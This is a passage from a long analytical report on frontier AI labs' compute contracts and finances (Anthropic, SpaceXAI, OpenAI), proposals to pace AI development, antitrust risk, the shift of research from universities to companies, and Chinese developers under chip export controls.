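| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | 26 October | Mowshowitz's rounded total |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Purchases and leases, including those signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

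Reuters found the $518 billion figure in a draft of the prospectus, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The SpaceX contract was then worth up to $84.5 billion, and it had grown to $120.5 billion by the October filing. Adding that $36 billion increase to the $518 billion gives $554 billion, which is within the range Forlini calculated from the October filing, so the first two totals probably measure much the same thing.

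Kahn's total is higher because it includes chip leases. Mowshowitz may have added all $321.4 billion of the leases that had not started by June to the $475 billion of cloud purchases, which gives $796 billion. The November totals also include later contracts. Adding the $150 billion to $175 billion of payments that they exclude would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

The firmest part is the $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean explains that if Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Anthropic has slightly more freedom under its Microsoft contract, because it can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

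Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Some suppliers, for example, still have to find financing or obtain permits. Subtracting that amount leaves $681.6 billion, so Anthropic must pay between $276 billion and about $680 billion regardless of use. The total is probably nearer the upper figure, since much of the difference consists of leases, and tenants normally owe rent on space they don't use.

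Most of Anthropic's compute commitments aren't due soon. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The rest is due from 2031 to 2045. The payments due by 2030 are a better test of whether Anthropic has promised too much than a comparison of the two-decade total with one year's revenue.

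### SpaceXAI as a landlord

SpaceXAI, then called xAI, became known for building quickly. It had the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1 running within 122 days in 2024. Less than two years later, SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic.

Under the May 2026 terms, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower rate for the first two months. Bloomberg calculated a total of nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). In return, Anthropic got about 325,000 Nvidia chips, which comes to around $5.30 per chip-hour. Google pays SpaceX more than twice as much per chip, though probably for newer chips.

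Either company could leave the contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Elon Musk wrote. SpaceX also had a legal reason to stress the exit clause, because American companies must usually publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX told the securities regulator that it didn't depend on a contract that was so easy to end, and that it could rent the chips to someone else or use them for its own models.

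That argument had become weaker by October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set SpaceX's description of the deal beside Anthropic's.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
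| Earliest exit | November 2026 | April and May 2027 |

One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5.03 billion. If it paid $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue didn't change, it would supply about half of the total. The $5.03 billion is close to the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied almost all of that compute. Anthropic paid extra for quick access to the chips and for the right to leave the deal.

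There is good evidence that the first deal was a retreat from one site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so one slow link can hold up all of them. These problems matter less to a tenant that uses the site for inference or smaller experiments. SpaceX kept training its next large model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the filing quoted by Willison (2026).

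Renting out a site that didn't suit Grok was a sensible hedge, especially with a 90-day exit. The later deals are harder to explain as hedges. Google's contract runs until mid-2029. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports another with the start-up Reflection AI, for $150 million a month. In September SpaceX's finance chief announced a further deal worth $1.11 billion a month from December, without naming the customer. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) treats the customer as new, but the deal could be part of Anthropic's expansion.

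These prices allow a crude estimate of how much compute is left for Grok. Google's $920 million a month buys about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If the newer deals cost the same per unit, SpaceX's tenants will use between 1.2 million and 1.5 million, depending on whether the unnamed customer is Anthropic. Epoch AI's forecast for Colossus 2, together with Colossus 1, implies a total of about 2.1 million in early 2027. That would leave SpaceX's own lab with 0.55 million to 0.9 million, or roughly 25% to 45% of the total, compared with about 0.6 million at the end of 2025. Prices may differ between the contracts, and construction may not match the forecast, but the lab's compute has probably grown much less than that of its main competitors.

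SpaceXAI's models were also behind. Musk said in November that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK. He predicted that Grok 5, which SpaceX had been training since at least May, would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. SpaceX has also bought Cursor, a popular programming tool, through which it can offer its models to the customers who have made Anthropic rich.

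xAI had very little revenue before the merger. Bloomberg reported that it lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. Renting chips to competitors now helps cover such losses. SpaceX also raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, so it wasn't forced to rent out chips for lack of cash.

SpaceX seems to have started renting out compute as a hedge, then found that it was a better business than selling Grok. If SpaceX gives Anthropic notice in 2027 and uses the chips for its own models, that would again suggest a hedge. If it signs even longer contracts, it will look more like a data-centre company that also runs a frontier lab.

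| Yardstick | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's share of AI compute | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Perhaps 25–45% of SpaceX's by early 2027 |
| Rivals' models and shares | Uses its own models; rents from Microsoft and Amazon | Uses its own models; rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX | Uses its own models; rents compute to Anthropic and Google |
| Research approaches | Mainly language models | Mainly language models | Mainly language models |
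| Commitments against annual revenue pace | $856 billion planned, about 17 times | $900.9 billion signed, about 11 times; the three cloud minimums alone, 3.5 times | Owns most of its compute; no comparable figure |

OpenAI's entry in the last row is a plan, which is easier to cut than a signed contract, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has taken the bigger risk. Anthropic has the firmest commitments of the three, but it also has the revenue and cash to support them. Its ability to switch between makes of chip wouldn't help if customers stopped paying for AI.

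### When revenue falls short

Suppose a developer expects revenue of 100 next year. It has committed to spend 60 on compute and has 25 of other costs, so it expects a profit of 15. If revenue turns out to be lower by a fraction *s*, its profit is

$$100(1-s) - 60 - 25 = 15 - 100s$$

A 20% revenue shortfall turns the profit of 15 into a loss of 5. A developer that could cut its compute bill in proportion would still make a profit of 7.

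Fast growth makes the problem worse, because a developer must order compute for the revenue it expects later. Suppose the same company expects revenue to double to 200, so it commits to 120 of compute and takes on 50 of other costs. If revenue grows by half instead, to 150, the company loses 20 and needs new money despite its fast growth.

Anthropic's figures show how long a real company could last. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale brought that to about $213 billion. Its costs other than compute were running at about $23 billion a year, excluding the charge for matching donations. After the first 12 months, the compute payments due by the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year.

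| Annual revenue, held constant | Shortfall in the first year | Yearly shortfall after that | Time until cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion (October's pace) | $13 billion | $60 billion | 4.3 years |
| $60 billion | $33 billion | $80 billion | 3.3 years |
| $40 billion | $53 billion | $100 billion | 2.6 years |

Anthropic could therefore survive for more than two years after losing half of its revenue, much longer than the headline total of $900 billion suggests. The calculation is partly pessimistic, because some of the other costs are stock pay and some suppliers may never deliver the capacity they promised. But it also assumes that Anthropic buys nothing beyond what it has already ordered, and Anthropic would probably need newer chips to keep its customers.

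Anthropic would presumably give up SpaceX's capacity first, and its expected obligations may already assume that it does. Anthropic expected to owe $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts about $45.8 billion of this under longer-term commitments and $4.3 billion under conditional ones. The remaining $19.7 billion is close to what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if it gave notice as soon as it could. A full year of SpaceX's capacity would cost around $35 billion. If this reading is right, leaving SpaceX wouldn't improve the figures in the table, and they would be worse if Anthropic stayed.

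In December 2025, before Anthropic signed most of these contracts, Dario Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Covering the payments after 2027 from revenue alone would take about $140 billion a year, 1.75 times October's pace. If Anthropic still follows this rule and doesn't count on its cash, it must think it has roughly a 90% chance of reaching that revenue.

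A shortfall at Anthropic would also affect its suppliers. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would lose about half its revenue within months and would have to find another tenant for older chips while other developers were cutting back. OpenAI would have less time to adjust than Anthropic because it is already losing money at a rate of about $44 billion a year before stock-based compensation.

### What the labs say about slowing down

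The leaders of all three labs have supported slowing AI development in some form, while their labs have kept building AI systems. In March 2023, Musk incorporated xAI and then signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Anthropic tells investors that it won't slow down alone. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but wants the other measures in its proposal for pacing development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also warns that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve its own AI. Rijo reports that in early November the company added that it might "imminently" reach the threshold in its safety policy for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Eight days later, it told investors that it had reached the threshold, based on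 what it expected from future models.

The models of racing discussed earlier support part of this argument, since a developer that holds back while its rivals continue gives up revenue without removing much of the danger. But "unable" is too strong. Anthropic's caution in buying compute in 2025 set it back, but a year later it had larger revenue than OpenAI. A developer can evidently fall behind on one input for a while and recover, although giving up a generation of models would set it back much further. Saying that it can slow down only if everyone does also gives a company a convenient reason to carry on, so its support for a joint slowdown is more credible if it accepts checks that rivals could verify.

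Compute contracts make a research slowdown more expensive, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe their payments if they agreed to do less research. They could use the spare chips to serve customers, but only if there were enough demand at a good price. A slowdown would therefore cost developers more after a wave of new data centres had opened than during a compute shortage, when they are turning customers away.

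On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average loss *L* when it predicts text:

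$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the training compute would cut the loss to about 1.78 and the perplexity to 5.9. Developers already calculate perplexity and, unlike a cap on compute, it reflects better methods as well as more chips.

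Anthropic replied four days later. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the lead author of that scaling-law paper, published Anthropic's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

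The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more capable. It could also report a misleadingly poor score, for example by testing a version it had trained less well on that kind of text. Perplexity might still work alongside audited compute and tests of what models can do. Kaplan's offer to collaborate suggests that the two companies disagree more about the measure than about the idea of a limit.

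Any agreement also carries a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement not to compete. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

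The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, and it isn't enough that several executives expressed similar opinions in public. The companies' conduct also weakens the plaintiffs' case, since Google alone announced four models in seven weeks that autumn. An actual agreement to delay models would be much riskier for the companies, because courts are severe on competitors who agree to limit output. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition endangered public safety.

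Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share safety tests or measurement methods. It would be a weak defence for an agreement to hold back products, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

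Developers may face lawsuits whichever course they choose. EconoTimes reports that in November, Californian non-profits asked a court to stop five groups of developers from building or releasing more capable systems, and from letting AI research such systems on its own.

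## Publication and market data: who does general-capability research

Companies build nearly all of the leading AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses Epoch AI's database, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies released 87 of them, universities released one, and the two collaborated on five. The report doesn't count government models separately, so any government models would be among the remaining two.

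Until about 2014, most of the important machine-learning models came from universities. According to earlier editions of the index, companies produced 32 such models in 2022 and universities produced 3. In 2023, the counts were 51 and 15. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) notes that Epoch found no university models for 2024.

A few companies account for most of the 2025 total. OpenAI released 19 notable models, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7, xAI 5 and Meta 3. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) released about half of the models on the list. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple released at most one each, which fits their reliance on other companies' models.

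### What counts as notable

Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any one of these tests:

- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- it cost more than $1 million to train (in 2023 dollars), or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher;
- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best model of its day at some task, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- it has similar historical importance, or Epoch's staff judge it to be as notable as the others.

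The cost test favours rich developers. If GPT-4.5's final training run cost $390 million, as Epoch estimates, the threshold is now at least $3.9 million. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, four GPUs running all year provide about $70,000 worth of computing, so reaching the threshold would take more than 50 years. But universities can also qualify through citations or benchmark results, so the cost test alone can't explain a ratio of 87 to 1.

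The counts also change after publication. The 2025 edition of the index included about 60 notable models for 2024, and the 2026 edition includes at least 98 for the same year. Epoch AI also gives different citation thresholds on different pages, with 1,000 on the data download page. The lower threshold would let in more university papers. These differences matter for small year-to-year changes, but hardly for the overall trend.

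### Universities still write most of the papers

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to identify authors' employers for about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 in the AI section of arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. Papers written only by company researchers rose from 729 to 2,594 a year, but the total number of papers grew just as fast, so their share stayed at 5.8%.

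Many more papers had both company and university authors. The model couldn't classify about a third of the papers, so Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of those from each year. If the other unclassified papers were similar, about 35% of all papers had a company author in 2021 and 36% in 2025. The samples are small, and the method counts government addresses as academic, but there is no sign of companies taking over the literature.

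Company and university researchers write fewer papers together than they would if authors teamed up at random. If a fifth of authors worked for companies and the rest for universities, a random team of five would include both kinds of researcher 67% of the time. Random teaming is a demanding standard, because most people write papers with their colleagues.

Companies' share is larger among papers on foundation models, the large general models that developers build other products on. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found 1,425 such papers from companies and 4,851 from universities. Google and Microsoft each published more of them than any university.

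Industry's share of papers has stayed fairly steady while its share of leading models has risen above 90%. A shortage of compute at universities would produce this pattern, since a researcher can write a good paper with four GPUs but can't train a frontier model. Companies also have less reason to publish than universities, which would hold down their share of papers even if they did much more of the research.

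### Researchers who leave universities

The best data on where AI researchers work come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026). *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* followed 42,000 researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It linked their publications to employment records held by the Census Bureau, so it could track people who had stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer other than a university, so it includes some hospitals and research institutes.

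| What is counted | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 92% |
| AI researchers in the United States, 2019 (Akcigit and colleagues) | 68% |
| AI papers on arXiv with a company author, 2025 (Maganur and Kejriwal) | About 36% |
| Papers on foundation models (*The Role of Computing Resources*) | 22% |
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 (Stanford HAI) | 11.5% |

Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left universities for industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years later, those in industry were writing 64% fewer papers than the comparison suggests they would have written at a university. They also earned 63% more and produced over six times as many patents. Patenting started from a low base, though, and their chance of patenting anything in a year rose by only six percentage points.

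The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the move, so the new job probably caused much of the change. But this kind of comparison can't rule out that some people chose industry because they had lost interest in publishing.

It is harder to say why people leave. After 2017, when the transformer paper came out, the share of young academics who moved to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while moves to other firms stayed flat. Those companies had the most compute, but they also paid very well. Between 2001 and 2021, annual pay for the top 1% of industry researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.9 million in constant dollars, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Pay and compute rose at the same companies in the same years, so these data can't separate their effects. Comparing academics who narrowly won time on a public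 supercomputer with those who narrowly missed out could help. If the winners stayed in universities longer, that would show that compute itself matters.

Where new AI PhDs go to work has changed since the Census data end. Industry hired 77% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022, according to the blog post *AI in Academia*. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives 63% for 2024, with 32% going to universities. The number of graduates grew by 22% in those two years, so companies hired about as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, and the increase went to universities. These figures are weak evidence about frontier developers, which hire only a small fraction of these graduates.

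### Whether company research covers fewer topics

Counting research approaches inside a firm is difficult, so several studies have counted the topics of its papers instead. The best-known study is now mainly of historical interest. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and treated each group as a topic. One of their measures of diversity is the Rao-Stirling index:

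$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic *i*, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, which is larger when they occur in the same papers less often. For two unrelated topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives 0.5 and a 90–10 split gives 0.18.

By this measure, AI research became more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying around 2017. Klinger and colleagues compared 1,000 papers that had company authors with 1,000 that did not, and repeated this 30 times with new samples. The company papers covered a narrower range on every measure they tried. Companies wrote more than others about language, vision, recommendations and computing hardware, and less about health, ethics and methods other than deep learning.

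The evidence is much weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, allowing for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other organisations are clearly distinguishable from zero, and three have the opposite sign. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the narrowest research, alongside Google and Microsoft. Organisations near the frontier may work on similar things whoever owns them.

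Another weakness of text-based measures is that papers can look alike without being about the same thing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that topics in the health and life sciences seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of this convergence. However, its authors think computer science papers have become more alike in substance, as the field gathers around deep learning and generative AI.

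A field can also concentrate and diversify at once. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked topics at five publication venues from 2017 to 2025. At one language-processing venue, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 a year, while older subjects such as machine translation stagnated. But new specialities kept appearing within language-model research. An index will therefore show narrowing if it counts language models as one topic, but may not if it counts the specialities separately.

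A narrow range of topics also does not imply unoriginal work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises research from 2024 in which papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and "disruptive", roughly meaning that later papers cite them instead of the work they built on. But Akcigit and colleagues cite Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found in 2025 that academics produce less novel work after moving to industry. Both findings could be right, because a company with a lot of compute can make an existing idea famous by showing that it works at scale.

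The most serious problem with using these studies to judge whether a firm hedges is that they all cover only published papers. A developer's publications would look the same whether it had three secret teams working on alternatives to language models or none.

### What company labs no longer publish

That problem has become worse since 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. Around the same time, Google reportedly told its researchers to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. DeepMind then tightened its review of papers.

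Companies as a whole are still publishing, but fewer of their papers are among the most cited. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, the number of papers written only by company researchers tripled between 2022 and 2025. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, Stanford HAI counts 19 from industry in 2022 and six in 2024.

This fits the idea that companies now keep their best work to themselves, but the fall may overstate the change. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers in 2024, so the count of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Some of the decline also began too early for GPT-4 to explain. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

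Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for only four. In 2020, the number of notable models with withheld code was about equal to the number with fully open code.

### Labs that gave up and labs that started

Several start-ups have stopped trying to train frontier models. Inflection and Adept let large firms hire their teams. Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national language model, shifted in 2024 to helping companies and governments use AI. In China, Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI stopped pre-training very large models early in 2025 and began building products on other developers' models.

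Well-known researchers have nevertheless been able to raise enormous sums for new labs.

| Lab | Founder | Money raised | Main supplier of compute | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | Google (TPUs) | Superintelligence, with no products planned before it |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025 | Nvidia, which agreed in March 2026 to supply at least a gigawatt | Its own models, and a service for adapting open ones |
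| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | About $1 billion in March 2026 | Not announced with the funding | Models that learn how the physical world behaves |
| Reflection AI | Two former DeepMind researchers | $2 billion in October 2025 | SpaceX | Open models |

These sums buy little compute by frontier standards. If Safe Superintelligence spent $2 billion on compute over three years at $2 per chip-hour, it could rent about 38,000 H100s, or roughly 4% of the research compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month in rent, so its $2 billion would cover 13 months. Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's systems could cost up to $50 billion, which is 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in its first round.

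Sutskever has argued that the gap is smaller than it looks, because the big developers use much of their compute for customers and divide the rest among many projects. He has a point about customers, but the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research would still be more than 20 times his lab's supply in the example above. His stronger argument is that the field again needs new ideas more than larger training runs. A lab with a better idea could test it on 38,000 chips, but to turn it into a frontier model, the lab would probably have to raise far more money or work with a company that already had the chips.

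Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, before it had released anything. One of its three founders, Daniel Gross, left for Meta that summer. Thinking Machines has paying customers, but most of its best-known founders have left. AMI Labs is too young to judge, but some work on alternatives to language models has moved there from Meta. Outside investors now fund LeCun's team to pursue his approach.

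The new labs are weak evidence of how easily anyone else could enter the field. All of their founders came from OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta, and journalists rarely write about researchers who tried to raise a billion dollars and failed. Three of the four labs in the table also get their chips from a company that either develops frontier models or supplies companies that do.

### Why small buyers struggle to rent chips

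Start-ups used to rent chips by the hour and stop when they ran out of money or ideas. 量子位 (2026), in *硅谷AI现状*, reports that some cloud companies now want multi-year contracts, up to 30% of the price in advance, and sometimes a guarantor. It adds that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

The prepayment is a bigger obstacle than the price. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s at $2.35 an hour each pays about $1.7 million a month, or $62 million over three years. A 30% prepayment is $18.5 million, due before the first experiment. That is 11 times a month's rent, and the start-up can't cancel the contract if the experiment fails.

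Cloud companies have good reasons for these terms. They borrow to buy chips that lose value every year, and a start-up may not exist in three years. They have little reason to take that risk when OpenAI or Anthropic will sign for everything a data centre can supply. But the terms remove the option to start small and wait, which is most valuable to a company that doesn't yet know whether its idea works. Customers also have to guess their needs years ahead, which encourages them to order too much and may be why some start-ups have been renting out spare servers.

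Clark and colleagues report that venture-capital firms now advertise access to chips to attract founders. Y Combinator, which funds very young companies, opened a cluster for its own start-ups in July. Brokers such as San Francisco Compute look for unused servers and rent them out in smaller amounts. These arrangements help a start-up fine-tune a model or serve its first customers, but they provide far fewer than the tens of thousands of linked chips that a frontier training run needs.

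### Chinese developers and scarce chips

China is the closest case to an experiment on how scarce compute affects research, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 for reasons unrelated to the quality of any particular lab. Chinese organisations still released 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. DeepSeek released four, Moonshot and Z.ai three each, and MiniMax two, although Z.ai and MiniMax spent only a few per cent as much on research compute as OpenAI.

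DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case. The company trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of saving compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Most of the arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones. Because the links were slow, engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and communicate at the same time.

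DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Meta had used 31 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier. DeepSeek noted that the $5.6 million excludes its earlier experiments. If DeepSeek spent $3.40 to $9.40 on other research for each dollar of the final run, the range Denain and Wu found at three other developers, the total would be $25 million to $58 million.

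Scarcity almost certainly caused some of this ingenuity. Nobody would have given up 15% of a chip's processing units to work around slow links if the links had been fast. The other savings are weaker evidence of scarcity's effect, because every developer wants them. Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, had published a large mixture-of-experts model in 2017, for example. Efficient developers also still need chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company but money wasn't.

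Chinese developers have had several ways around the restrictions, which makes the experiment less clean. Some bought chips before the rules took effect, some learned from American models through distillation, and many rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A new American rule targets these rentals. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

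Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. The Business Times reported this from unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of computation and nothing else limits the pace, a doubling means that Moonshot gets half its compute from abroad. If progress also depends on labour, then under the exponents in Greenblatt's model, Moonshot would have to lose nearly 80% of its research compute to slow down that much. The forecast may also be too pessimistic, since a company hoping for a licence has reason to stress the harm.

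The rule should provide better evidence about cause than the publication data, because it affects labs according to where they rent their chips, regardless of how good their researchers are. If compute is what limits them, labs that relied on foreign data centres should fall further behind Chinese labs with enough chips at home over the next year. If they keep pace with those labs, better methods can make up for more lost compute than Moonshot expects. The comparison will be difficult if the United States also succeeds in stopping distillation, since the labs would then lose chips and a source of training data at the same time.
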